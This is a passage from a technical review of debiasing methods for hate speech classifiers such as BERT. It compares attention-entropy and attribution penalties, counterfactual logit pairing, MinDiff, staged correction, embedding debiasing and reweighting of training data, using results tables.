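On real tweets, F1 for misogynous tweets fell from 70.2 with ordinary training to 60.5 even with the full list, and to 43.7 when the two words were left out of it. A penalty on mostly irrelevant words should have had little effect, so drops this large suggest that it made training unstable. The large variation between runs is consistent with this.

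### Penalising narrow attention

The method that Attanasio and colleagues propose, entropy-based attention regularisation (EAR), needs no list. It uses the attention entropy described earlier, which is low when BERT builds its representation of a word mostly from the word itself. EAR averages the entropy over all words in a text, does this for each of BERT's 12 layers, and subtracts the total from the loss:

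$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \alpha \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} H^{\ell}$$

$H^{\ell}$ is the average entropy in layer $\ell$. Higher entropy lowers the loss, so training spreads each word's attention more widely. As in the earlier example, the differences are small. In a text of 20 words, the entropy can only range from about 2.95 to 3.00, so $\alpha$ must be large enough for such differences to matter.

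Attanasio and colleagues compared EAR with ordinary training and the SOC penalty on three datasets. They measured AUC on template sentences and weighted F1 on both templates and real tweets. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the hateful and harmless classes in proportion to their size.

| Dataset | Training | Subgroup AUC, templates | BPSN AUC, templates | Weighted F1, templates | Weighted F1, real tweets |
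|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | ordinary | 0.710 | 0.666 | 58.2 | 69.6 |
| Misogyny, English | SOC penalty | 0.781 | 0.766 | 51.9 | 57.4 |
| Misogyny, English | EAR | 0.801 | 0.752 | 62.6 | 70.9 |
| Misogyny, Italian | ordinary | 0.473 | 0.475 | 39.7 | 81.6 |
| Misogyny, Italian | SOC penalty, translated list | 0.455 | 0.459 | 46.3 | 80.3 |
| Misogyny, Italian | EAR | 0.486 | 0.487 | 40.6 | 83.3 |
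| Many kinds of hate, English | ordinary | 0.694 | 0.671 | 50.2 | 64.7 |
| Many kinds of hate, English | SOC penalty | 0.562 | 0.556 | 33.8 | 76.5 |
| Many kinds of hate, English | EAR | 0.743 | 0.713 | 40.1 | 83.1 |

The best evidence for EAR comes from the English misogyny data, where it improved every score over ordinary training. The classifier trained with EAR correctly labeled as not misogynous a tweet by a woman who wrote under the #MeToo hashtag about having been raped and harassed. Both the ordinary classifier and the one with the SOC penalty had flagged the tweet as misogynous.

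On the Italian templates, all three classifiers had AUCs slightly below 0.5, so they ranked hateful and harmless sentences no better than chance. The small increase from 0.473 to 0.486 is therefore almost no evidence about bias. EAR improved F1 on real Italian tweets, but F1 measures detection rather than bias.

Results on the third dataset are harder to interpret because 88% of its training tweets are hateful. EAR raised all the AUC scores, but weighted F1 on the templates fell from 50.2 to 40.1. Half of the template sentences are hateful, so a program that flagged every sentence would have a weighted F1 of 33.3. The EAR classifier therefore came closer than the ordinary one to flagging everything, although it ranked the sentences better.

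The high score of 83.1 on real tweets has the same explanation, since flagging every tweet would score about 82.8. A website would have to raise the threshold considerably to benefit from the better ranking.

Wang and colleagues retested EAR on BERT and RoBERTa, with less encouraging results. On Civil Comments, it reduced individual unfairness, the average change in probability after an identity swap, in only 2 of 12 comparisons, the worst result of the six training methods they tried. On the second Jigsaw collection, it did so in 6 of 12. One possible reason is that wide attention also mixes a group's name into the representations of the other words, so the classifier may still rely on the name indirectly.

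### Penalising the effect of an identity swap

A developer can also penalise the unequal treatment itself. Counterfactual logit pairing, the method of Garg and colleagues, compares each training comment $x$ with a version $x'$ in which another identity term replaces the original one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(x) + \lambda \sum_x \mathbb{E}_{x'} \left| g(x) - g(x') \right|$$

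Here $g$ is the classifier's raw score before conversion to a probability, and $\lambda$ has the same role as $\alpha$. To save time, training uses one randomly chosen swap per comment instead of the full average. The paper's ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity probability of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. These correspond to raw scores of about 3.9 and −3.9. The pair therefore adds 7.8 to the loss if $\lambda$ is 1, and 0.39 if it is 0.05.

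The method needs a list of interchangeable identity terms but no group labels in the training data. Garg and colleagues trained with 35 terms and held out 15 others for testing. Here the swap gap is the average difference in probability on short harmless comments. The last two columns give the average difference between groups in the share of comments classified correctly.

| λ | Swap gap, training terms | Swap gap, other terms | Group gap, harmless comments | Group gap, toxic comments |
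|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

The weakest penalty improved all four measures. Stronger penalties nearly eliminated the swap gap for the training terms, but the classifier caught toxic comments less equally across groups. The benefit for other terms was small at every strength, so this method also depends on a complete list of terms. Overall AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964, so it would not have revealed any of these differences on its own.

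With $\lambda = 5$, the sentences about gay and straight people both scored 0.14. When Garg and colleagues instead replaced the groups' names with a placeholder, both scored 0.61, which would count as toxic at a threshold of 0.5. The classifier had transferred the names' association with abuse to the placeholder, whereas logit pairing had removed most of that association.

Logit pairing achieved this by making the classifier treat identity terms almost as if they were the same word. The average cosine similarity between their embeddings, which is 1 for embeddings pointing in the same direction, rose from 0.25 to 0.87. This is a problem for comments that are insulting only when aimed at a particular group. Among test comments with identity terms, the classifier missed 83 toxic ones that the ordinary classifier had caught, and newly classified only 20 correctly. In 27 of the 83, an author judged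 that swapping the group would legitimately change the label.

Applying the penalty only to harmless comments did not solve this. The embeddings still became very similar, and the swap gap on toxic comments fell from 0.241 to 0.029. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* proposes a more selective version that pairs a sentence only with swaps to which a language model assigns a similar probability. A stereotype about one group would then often have no counterpart, and the classifier could keep treating it differently from the same sentence about another group.

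TensorFlow's *Counterfactual Logit Pairing for Model Remediation*, a guide for users of Google's machine learning library, advises against the method when an identity term legitimately changes the prediction. One example is a classifier that detects whether a text refers to a particular group.

A classifier can also have a low swap gap and still be useless. Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues, in *Replication of "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness"*, trained classifiers on the same Wikipedia comments but evaluated them on Civil Comments. They found the same general trends, but the strong penalty got the gap close to zero by labelling most comments non-toxic. A classifier that never flags anything passes every swap test, so developers should report both the gap and the share of toxic comments caught.

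### Matching the scores of two groups

MinDiff, a method from Google, penalises differences between the scores of separate sets of real texts, so it needs no swapped sentences. To equalise false positive rates, it compares harmless texts associated with a group to other harmless texts. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, use this loss:

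$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \text{MMD}(A, B)$$

$A$ and $B$ are the two sets of scores, and MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. It compares how similar scores are within each set with how similar they are across the sets:

$$\text{MMD}(A, B) = \overline{k(a, a')} + \overline{k(b, b')} - 2\,\overline{k(a, b)}$$

A bar means the average over all pairs. The function $k$ is 1 for equal scores and approaches 0 as the scores move apart. One choice is $k(a, b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/l^2}$, with $l = 0.1$. Suppose two harmless comments about a group score 0.3 and 0.5, and two other harmless comments score 0.1 and 0.2. The averages within the sets are 0.51 and 0.68, and the average between the sets is 0.10, so the penalty is about 1.0. If both sets scored 0.1 and 0.2, the penalty would be 0.

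An earlier version penalised the correlation between scores and group membership. Prost and colleagues suspect that this matches only the average and spread of the scores, so other differences can remain. They compared the correlation and MMD penalties on census data, training a small network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. With ordinary training, accuracy was 84.5% and the false positive rates for men and women differed by 0.12. The correlation penalty could not reduce this gap below 0.02, and by then accuracy had dropped to about 65%. The MMD penalty reduced the gap to less than 0.01 with accuracy above 83%.

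They also tested both versions on one of Google's production classifiers, whose subject they do not specify. With the correlation penalty, the false positive rate for the protected group was 5.22 times that of the majority. With MMD, it was still 2.82 times as high. Neither version noticeably changed performance on the main task.

MinDiff replaces the word list with group labels, which the classifier needs only during training and only for some of the texts. This is an advantage when the groups are defined by who wrote the comments, because those comments may not contain any identity terms. MinDiff could therefore address bias against a group's way of speaking, which a penalty on identity terms cannot do.

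However, the labels can be hard to get. In *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*, Prost and Beutel (2020) note that many users never state their demographic group or later delete the information. They add that Google previously used adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the group from the classifier's internal data. This training too often made the classifier deteriorate, so they switched to MinDiff, which Google has used in several content moderation classifiers.

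A large network can bring the MinDiff penalty close to 0 without becoming fair. If it fits the training data perfectly, it scores every harmless training text close to 0, whichever group the text concerns. The scores for the two groups then match, so the penalty is nearly 0 and has almost no effect on training. The classifier may still make more mistakes about one group on new texts.

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, tested MinDiff on image classifiers. In one test, networks learned to recognise blond hair in celebrity photos in which only 6% of the blond people were men. MinDiff reduced the gap between the sexes in small networks but had almost no effect in networks large enough to fit all the training photos. In the small networks, the results depended heavily on batch size, the number of examples in each training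 step. At a batch size of 128, an average batch contains only about one blond man, so the penalty has very little to compare.

Stopping training early helped, as did penalising large weights. Another remedy, called flooding, keeps the ordinary loss from falling to 0 by replacing it with

$$\mathcal{L}'_{\text{task}} = \left| \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - b \right| + b$$

where $b$ is a small number such as 0.05. Once the loss falls below $b$, further improvement on the training data counts against the network. With suitable remedies, the large networks became fairer than the small ones.

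Veldanda and colleagues did not test text classifiers, but the problem could easily occur in them, since BERT has over 100 million weights and developers often train it on only a few thousand comments. Explanation penalties are less vulnerable because a classifier can label every training text correctly and still give "Muslim" a high SOC score, in which case the penalty remains.

### Choosing the attribution and the strength

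Developers could also penalise attributions other than SOC. Wang and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa with penalties on several others, using the same data on race, gender and religion as their detection test. Their penalty is the average attribution of the identity words in a comment. For gradient methods, they tried the L2 norm and the L1 norm, which adds up absolute values. They left out DeepLift, DecompX and KernelSHAP because training needs the gradient of the penalty, which is hard to compute for these methods.

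Penalties based on attention and on input × gradient with the L2 norm gave the best overall balance of accuracy and fairness. Occlusion had been the best method for detecting bias in BERT, so the method that detects bias best isn't necessarily the best one to use in the penalty. Penalising input × gradient also leaves occlusion available for checking the result.

The most consistent benefit was a smaller gap in false negative rates for race, gender and religion. Individual unfairness fell for race, and the gap in accuracy fell for gender. The gap in false positive rates shrank reliably only for religion. For BERT on Civil Comments, that gap had been at most half a point for race and gender, so it had little room to shrink. A classifier with a small gap can still produce many false positives if it overreacts equally to both groups' names.

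Penalising integrated gradients can narrow one gap while widening another. For race, the L1 version reduced the false negative gap from 8.9 to 2.1 points, and accuracy fell only from 79.0% to 78.0%. The L2 version was tuned to reduce the false positive gap, but that gap grew from 1.0 to 3.7 points. This penalty would therefore be the wrong fix if the main complaint is that the classifier removes harmless comments about a group.

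These results depend on how Wang and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty. For most methods they tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 100 and picked the one with the highest harmonic mean of accuracy and fairness on validation data, where fairness is 100 minus the unfairness score:

$$\text{Balance} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{accuracy} \cdot \text{fairness}}{\text{accuracy} + \text{fairness}}$$

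Suppose a weak penalty gives 80% accuracy and an unfairness of 10, and a stronger one gives 79% and 3. Someone who looks only at accuracy would choose the weak penalty, but the stronger one has a better balance (87.1 against 84.7) and would be chosen under this rule. Dimanov and colleagues (2020) tuned for accuracy alone and reached less favourable conclusions about such penalties. Wang and colleagues attribute those conclusions to that choice.

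They also tuned separately for each measure of fairness, so the best results for false negatives and for individual unfairness may come from different classifiers. A developer can deploy only one, and so needs to decide before tuning which measure matters most. With a small validation set, the gaps between groups are unreliable, so individual unfairness is a safer target, provided the classifier still catches enough toxic comments.

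Penalising input × gradient with the L1 norm gave an average individual unfairness of 1.47 for race. Wang and colleagues' most striking result came from combining this penalty with rebalanced training data, which reduced the figure to 0.000. They give no accuracy for the combination, which matters because a classifier that gave every comment the same score would also reach 0.

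## Staged correction: the end-to-end framework and its results

The fixed-list penalty of Kennedy and colleagues needs a word list before training starts and applies at every training step. Cai and colleagues combine their detector with a similar penalty in a single training run, which they call staged correction, so nobody has to write a list. The classifier first trains freely and makes mistakes, then trains with a penalty on the words behind them, and finally trains freely again.

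Each stage lasts 1,000 iterations:

| Stage | Iterations | Debiasing list | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 1–1,000 | grows as the detector adds words | ordinary |
| Correction | 1,001–2,000 | stays fixed | ordinary plus penalty |
| Stabilisation | 2,001–3,000 | no longer in use | ordinary |

The list stays the same throughout the correction stage, even if a word on it stops causing errors, and the detector doesn't look for new words. This could be a weakness, because a classifier that loses one spurious cue may pick up another. For example, words such as "stayed" became much more influential after Kennedy and colleagues applied their penalty. A developer could run the detector again in the last stage to catch such replacements.

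Staging should also save time, because training with the SOC penalty took Kennedy and colleagues almost four times as long as training without it. If the same ratio holds here, using the penalty for only a third of the training would roughly halve the total training time, not counting the detector's own SOC calculations.

### The penalty

During the correction stage, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, e(x) \sum_{w \in x \cap S} [\phi(w)]^2$$

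This is the penalty of Kennedy and colleagues with one new factor, $e(x)$, which is 1 if the classifier mislabels the text $x$ and 0 otherwise. Cai and colleagues set the strength $\lambda$ to 0.1.

In the earlier example, the word "immigrants" raised a harmless post's probability of hate from 0.25 to 0.85. The classifier flags the post by mistake, and the word's attribution is 0.6, so the penalty is 0.1 × 1 × 0.6² = 0.036. A hateful post that the classifier flags because of the same word adds no penalty, however high the attribution. The harmless post also stops adding to the penalty once its score falls below the threshold, even if "immigrants" still has some influence.

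The penalty is much smaller than the ordinary loss for this post, which is −ln(0.15), or about 1.90. But the penalty falls only if "immigrants" contributes less, while training can reduce the ordinary loss by changing the effect of any word in the post.

The penalty strength of 0.1 comes from Kennedy and colleagues, who measured attribution on the raw scores, where it can be well above 1. Cai and colleagues define attribution as a difference in probability, which can't exceed 1, so a single word adds at most 0.1 to the loss and the same strength gives a weaker correction. But Cai and colleagues also describe the penalty as very high when the correction stage begins, so their program may use raw scores. Anyone who reimplements the method should check the scale before copying the number.

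The formula also applies to false negatives, where it can make the error worse. Suppose a hateful post about immigrants gets a probability of 0.4, and "immigrants" accounts for 0.3 of it. The classifier has missed the post, so the penalty applies. Training can reduce the penalty only by reducing the word's contribution, which lowers the score further. The ordinary loss pushes the score up much more strongly, so the damage is probably small. Still, the detector chooses its words from false positives, so it would make sense to apply the penalty only to false positives.

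### Results on the Gab Hate Corpus

Cai and colleagues compared staged correction with ordinary training and with a penalty on the 25-word manual list. They applied this penalty throughout training at the same strength. All three versions used BERT and ran for 3,000 iterations, with ten random seeds each. For staged correction, they saved the classifier that did best on validation data in each stage. The test set had 264 hateful and 2,491 harmless posts.

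The table gives the mean scores in per cent. The last two columns are estimates calculated from mean precision and recall.

| Training | Accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall | False positives | Missed hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.0 | 48.6 | 41.5 | 59.2 | 220 | 108 |
| Manual list | 86.9 | 44.9 | 37.9 | 55.8 | 242 | 117 |
| Staged, after vanilla stage | 86.3 | 48.5 | 38.0 | 67.1 | 289 | 87 |
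| Staged, after correction | 88.9 | 47.2 | 43.7 | 51.7 | 176 | 127 |
| Staged, after stabilisation | 89.1 | 48.0 | 45.1 | 52.5 | 169 | 125 |

Compared with ordinary training, the complete procedure wrongly flagged about 51 fewer harmless posts and missed about 17 more hateful ones. The false positive rate fell from about 9% to 7%, while the share of hateful posts that the classifier missed rose from 41% to 47%. The trade-off is worthwhile only for a website that considers a missed hateful post less than three times as bad as a wrongly flagged harmless one.

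Staged correction had the highest accuracy of the three methods, but a program that flagged nothing would score higher, at 90.4%. The F1 scores of 48.0 and 48.6 are too close to rank, since F1 varied between seeds with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points.

The 6.6-point drop in recall is also better established than the 3.6-point gain in precision. With ten runs per method, the drop in recall is much larger than chance would normally produce, but precision varied a lot between runs of staged correction.

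Raising the ordinary classifier's threshold would also reduce false positives and increase misses, without any debiasing, because the classifier would flag fewer posts. To test whether staged correction does better, one could raise the threshold until the ordinary classifier also misses 125 hateful posts, then compare the two methods' false positives. Cai and colleagues report neither this comparison nor a threshold-free score such as AUC.

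False positives fell from 289 after the first stage to 169 at the end. More than half of that improvement would probably have happened without the correction, since ordinary training for the same 3,000 iterations reduced them to 220.

The manual list did worse than ordinary training on every measure, and its F1 was clearly below that of staged correction. Cai and colleagues suspect that a penalty applied throughout training keeps the classifier from finding a good solution. They may be right, but the two methods also used different word lists, so the experiment can't show whether the list or the timing made the difference. Two more runs would help settle this, one with the manual list only in the middle stage and one with the detector's list throughout.

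The manual list's result is surprising because an SOC penalty of this strength had raised F1 in earlier work, by 1.6 points when Kennedy and colleagues used it on Gab posts and by 4.1 in the reproduction by Purohit and colleagues. Their test sets contained a larger share of hateful posts, which makes a high F1 easier to reach, but that doesn't explain why the penalty helped in those two experiments and hurt in this one. Until someone finds the reason, the manual list's poor result here is weak evidence against fixed lists in general.

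### What happens to the listed words, and whether bias returns

The penalty dropped sharply in fewer than 100 iterations, while the ordinary part of the loss jumped, presumably because the classifier could no longer use evidence it had been relying on. The ordinary loss then recovered, and by the end of training it was the lowest of the three methods. Cai and colleagues suggest that ruling out irrelevant words left the classifier fewer wrong solutions to search through. But this loss was measured on the training posts, and F1 on the test posts shows no matching gain.

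The main evidence of reduced bias is a lower FPP. When correction used the manual list, the listed words had an average FPP of about 0.1, compared with 0.3 in an uncorrected classifier. With staged correction, the average for the detector's 32 words started much higher and ended close to 0.

That looks better than the manual list, but the two averages cover different words. The detector also picked its words early in training for their extremely high FPPs, which would have fallen somewhat even without a penalty. A fair comparison would track the same 32 words in a classifier with ordinary training. If the FPPs come from training posts, which is where the detector gets its counts, part of the fall may be due only to BERT memorising the labels of those posts.

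Cai and colleagues acknowledge a risk in the last stage. The training data still link group names with hate, so once the penalty is gone, the model can again lower its loss by relying on them. The attribution of the listed words did begin to rise, but their FPP kept falling and mean precision increased from 43.7% to 45.1%, so in this experiment the renewed reliance did not cause more false positives overall.

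However, a website that keeps training its classifier on new posts would go on without the penalty for much longer than a thousand iterations. The standard deviation of precision also rose from 2.3 points after the correction stage to 5.2 after stabilisation, so some of the ten classifiers must have ended up considerably worse than average.

Cai and colleagues call the last stage optional, and its average gain of 0.8 F1 points is again within the variation between seeds. A cautious developer could stop after the correction stage, or measure attribution regularly during the last stage and keep the latest version in which attribution is still low.

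### How the correction spreads to other words

Penalising one word also changes how the classifier treats related words. BERT gives words of similar meaning similar embeddings and processes them all with the same weights. When training adjusts those weights so that "muslims" contributes less, "islamic" tends to contribute less too.

To test this, Cai and colleagues used the six-word list that the detector produces with higher thresholds, which includes "muslims", "islam" and "jews". They tracked the attributions of six words that were not on it. "Muslim", "islamic" and "jewish" have embeddings close to those of several listed words, "homosexuality" and "black" are each moderately close to one, and "race" is close to none. The attributions of the first three rose and fell with those of the listed words, while those of the other three followed less closely. The effects of different listed words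 also seemed to add together, since "islamic" is close to both "muslims" and "islam".

The pattern fits the explanation, but six words are a small sample, and a correlation shows only that two attributions move together, not how much the unlisted word's attribution falls.

Cai and colleagues conclude that a debiasing list should be short. Correcting a listed word also partly corrects its neighbours, and every unnecessary word on the list may weaken evidence that the classifier needs. Their own results give little direct support for this, because the 32-word list did better than the 25-word manual one. They don't report an F1 for the six-word list, which would have been the most useful test.

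This spread helps if correcting "muslims" also reduces false positives for "islamic", but it does harm if correcting "homo" or "fucking" makes the classifier less sensitive to slurs and insults with similar embeddings. None of the six unlisted words was a slur, so the experiment couldn't detect this harm. The loss of sensitivity might explain some of the additional missed posts, and a developer can check by measuring recall separately on hateful posts that contain slurs.

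Research on language models has found side effects between whole groups. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried four ways of reducing bias in ten models. Each attempt targeted gender, race, religion or profession, and the team then measured all four. Its measure combines a model's ability to recognise sensible sentences with the absence of a preference for stereotyped ones:

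$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100 - \text{SS})}{50}$$

LMS is the percentage of examples in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to an unrelated one, and SS is the percentage in which it prefers a stereotype to its opposite. If LMS is 90 and SS is 60, the combined score is 90 × 40/50 = 72. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases, and scores for the other kinds of bias worsened significantly in 31.5%. Some of these losses come from poorer language rather than stronger stereotypes, because a drop in LMS also lowers the score.

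Averages can hide such side effects. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three language models to avoid gender bias in multiple-choice questions. Accuracy also rose on questions about every other attribute they tested, such as age, religion and disability. But half of the questions give too little information for a definite answer, so the right choice is "unknown" or similar. Among these questions, all three models became significantly worse at those about physical appearance, and one also became worse at those about sexual orientation and disability.

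Neither experiment used an attribution penalty or a hate speech classifier, so the percentages don't apply to staged correction. They are still a good reason to measure errors for groups missing from the debiasing list. The groups missing from the Gab list include women, lesbians and transgender people.

### Whether cleaner embeddings would help

Cai and colleagues suggest addressing part of the problem earlier, by starting from embeddings in which group names are far from words that express strong feelings. Correcting an insult would then be less likely to affect the name of a group. The idea is appealing because developers could clean the embeddings once and use them in many classifiers, but experiments with other classifiers suggest it is harder than it seems.

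Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, trained a neural network to identify people's occupations from 397,340 short biographies. The standard way to debias embeddings is to find a direction $g$ that separates pairs such as "he" and "she", and then remove it from each gender-neutral word's embedding $w$:

$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\, g$$

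The result is then rescaled to length 1. Words that really are about gender, such as "she" and "mr", keep their component along $g$. The strong version removes that component too, and gives both members of a pair like "he" and "she" the same embedding.

The team measured bias by comparing the share of women with the share of men whom the classifier identified correctly in each occupation, then averaging the difference over 28 occupations. They also trained a second classifier to predict each person's gender from the network's internal representation of the biography.

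| Method | Accuracy, occupation | Gap between women and men | Accuracy, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Standard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Standard debiasing made the classifier more biased. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in the original embeddings each has a small, fairly random gender component. Together, these components obscure the few words that reveal the person's gender. Standard debiasing removes this noise but leaves "she" and "he" untouched, so gender becomes easier to detect from the text. Strong debiasing also removes the signal, by removing the gender direction from every word and merging the pairs. Both steps are necessary, because the first alone left a larger gap (0.103) than the original embeddings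 did.

Something similar could happen in a hate speech classifier if developers cleaned ordinary words but not "Muslim". The strong version would give "Muslim", "Jew" and "Christian" the same embedding, so the classifier could not treat them differently. But it could still learn to associate that embedding with hate, as the classifier of Garg and colleagues did with a placeholder. It also could not recognise a stereotype that depends on which group the text names.

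Prost and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed while they trained the network. Developers who adapt BERT usually let training change all its weights, which can undo the debiasing. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*. They filtered a set of online comments so that every training comment containing "people" was toxic. Before training, the words closest to "people" in the model's representation included "women", "things" and "citizens". Afterwards, because the data linked "people" with toxic comments, they included "stupidity", "idiots" and "coward".

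A perfect link like this is artificial, but the team reports that the main findings also hold for weaker ones. Clean embeddings would therefore not stay clean on a corpus like Gab's unless something kept them in place. Chew and colleagues try to do this with a penalty for moving each word's representation away from where it started:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{m} d\big(M_\theta(w_m),\, M_{\theta_0}(w_m)\big)$$

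$M_\theta(w_m)$ is the current representation of the $m$-th word in a text, and $M_{\theta_0}(w_m)$ is its representation before training. $d$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction. To measure the penalty's effect, the team took the 100 nearest neighbours of "people" before and after training and compared the toxicity scores a reference classifier gave them. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average change was 28.7 with ordinary training and 1.9 with the penalty. Training on unfiltered comments gave 2.8.

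This method needs no word list, and it could be combined with cleaned embeddings. By itself, it preserves the original model's associations, including prejudiced ones. Chew and colleagues tested it on words like "people" and "movie", so its effect on unequal treatment of groups has not yet been measured.

### Missing tests and later work

Cai and colleagues tested staged correction with only one model and one corpus. They did not try it on the news articles that Kennedy and colleagues had used to expose false positives in classifiers trained on Gab. They also did not swap identity terms or compare error rates between groups. The overall drop in false positives could therefore come mainly from posts with political words such as "liberal" and "communist", with little improvement for posts about gay people or Muslims.

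Wang and colleagues ran both of the missing fairness tests for attribution penalties on two other datasets and found that the penalties often reduce unequal treatment. But they penalised identity words from a fixed vocabulary, so their results support attribution penalties in general and don't show that the detector or the three stages improve on them.

The framework's code is public, but other researchers seem to have done little with it, and no independent replication appears to exist. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Bias Mitigation Methods for Hate Speech Detection* (Fillies, Wawerek and Paschke, 2025) groups it with methods that change how a model is trained. Fillies et al. take published results as given and include no experiments of their own.

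The most similar method comes from a slightly older paper, *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection* (Bose, Aletras and colleagues, 2022). Bose and colleagues also build a list of words from a classifier's mistakes and penalise the attribution of those words. They make a new list after every pass through the training data, so they can drop some words and add others. They look for the causes of false negatives as well as false positives.

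The method needs a small set of labelled texts from the setting where the classifier will be used. For each text that the classifier wrongly flags, it collects the words with the highest attributions. It keeps those that are also among the strongest signs of hate in the training data, but drops any that rank high in a correctly flagged text.

Bose and colleagues trained BERT on one of three hate speech datasets and tested it on another, in all six combinations. With ordinary training, the average F1, giving equal weight to hateful and harmless texts, was 57.3. It rose to between 58.4 and 58.9 with the changing list, depending on the attribution method, to between 57.6 and 58.8 with a fixed list of group names, and to between 58.8 and 59.0 with both. These gains are small, but they were measured on unfamiliar data, and staged correction has not been tested that way.

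These experiments measure detection rather than fairness. The rule for dropping words also has a weakness similar to the FPP filter's. If "Muslim" has a high attribution in a single hateful text that the classifier flags correctly, the rule prevents it from being listed as a cause of false positives, no matter how many harmless texts about Muslims the classifier flags. That may be one reason adding the fixed list of group names usually helped a little.

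## Changing the training data instead of the training objective

An attribution penalty leaves the training data unchanged, including the link between group names and hate. A developer can instead weaken that link in the data and then train the classifier with an ordinary loss.

### Adding harmless texts

Dixon and colleagues blamed the high scores for "gay" on a shortage of harmless comments with the word. For each of the most affected identity terms, they added harmless texts until toxic texts made up the same share of texts with that term as of the whole dataset. They did this separately for each range of text lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and their classifier was sensitive to length.

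If $n$ comments contain a term, $h$ is the share of them that are toxic, and $p$ is the share of all comments that are toxic, the number of texts to add is

$$n \left( \frac{h}{p} - 1 \right)$$

In the Wikipedia collection, 57.4% of the 868 comments containing "gay" are toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. Bringing the word's rate down to the overall rate takes about 4,300 additional harmless texts, or about 3,500 for the training portion alone. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 texts across all words, so "gay" probably accounted for most of them. Cai and colleagues' misuse detector cannot list "gay" on this data because too many of the comments containing it are toxic, but balancing adds the most texts for such words.

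Harmless comments with rare identity terms are hard to collect, so the team took passages containing these terms from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were harmless. Of 1,000 passages checked, 99.5% were. Adding the passages to the training data reduced the false positive difference on the template sentences from 7.41 to 5.29 and the false negative difference from 3.67 to 3.07. (These figures are a tenth of the published sums, which seem to cover ten copies of each classifier.) Adding 4,620 random article passages instead gave 7.77 and 3.69, so the improvement came from the identity terms, not the extra text. AUC on ordinary comments barely changed.

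Harmless texts added to the training data may differ in style from what people write on the site. A classifier can then learn that "gay" is harmless in encyclopedic prose and still flag it in a chat. Adding harmless texts is a good choice when false positives are the main complaint and the developer has some that resemble the site's own content.

### Identity-swapped copies

A developer can make new training texts from existing ones by copying each text that names a group, replacing that name with another group's and keeping the label. The Python package *FairLangProc* (2025) offers a two-sided version of this method, which keeps both texts, and a one-sided version, which discards the original.

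Suppose 60 of 100 comments with "gay" are toxic, but only 5 of 100 with "straight". After two-sided swapping, each word occurs in 200 comments, of which 65 are toxic, so treating the two words differently no longer helps the classifier fit the training data. But 32.5% is still far above the average for all comments, so treating both words as evidence of toxicity does help. Adding harmless texts that contain these words removes this incentive by bringing the share of toxic comments for each word down to the average.

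In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang and colleagues tested gender swapping on 12,097 tweets labelled sexist or normal. Adding 2,723 gender-swapped tweets cut the false positive difference from 0.147 to 0.047 and the false negative difference from 0.204 to 0.050. The classifier did not get better at recognising sexism. Its AUC on the templates fell slightly, from 0.673 to 0.651, which could be chance.

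Zhang and colleagues object that swapping can produce nonsense such as "He gives birth" and becomes impractical with many groups. With 50 terms, one comment could have 49 copies. The copied label may also be wrong when an insult depends on a stereotype about one group. Wang and colleagues' race results showed that consistency under swaps does not guarantee equal error rates. The method suits a few groups with natural counterparts, such as women and men.

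### Weighting the texts

Zhang and colleagues prefer to leave the texts alone and change how much each one counts in the loss. They treat the dataset as a distorted sample from an ideal one, in which toxicity is equally common whichever group a text names. To recover the ideal, they give each text the weight

$$w = \frac{Q(y)}{P(y \mid z)}$$

Here $y$ is the text's label and $z$ is the group it names. $P(y \mid z)$ is how common the label is among texts that name this group, and $Q(y)$ is how common it should be, which the team sets to the label's share of the whole dataset. A toxic comment containing "gay" gets a weight of 0.096/0.574, or 0.17, and a harmless one gets 0.904/0.426, or 2.12. Toxic comments then make up 9.6% of the total weight of comments containing "gay", the same share as in the whole dataset.

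The team first trains a simple classifier to estimate $P(y \mid z)$ from the identity terms and the text's length, then computes the weights and trains the real classifier with them. The table compares this method with adding harmless texts. Both differences are measured on template sentences, and lower is better.

| Dataset | Training data | AUC, ordinary comments | False positive difference | False negative difference |
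|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | original | 0.960 | 7.41 | 3.67 |
| Wikipedia comments | harmless texts added | 0.959 | 5.29 | 3.07 |
| Wikipedia comments | weighted | 0.956 | 4.80 | 2.49 |
| Civil Comments | original | 0.928 | 3.09 | 3.32 |
| Civil Comments | harmless texts added | 0.928 | 0.18 | 3.11 |
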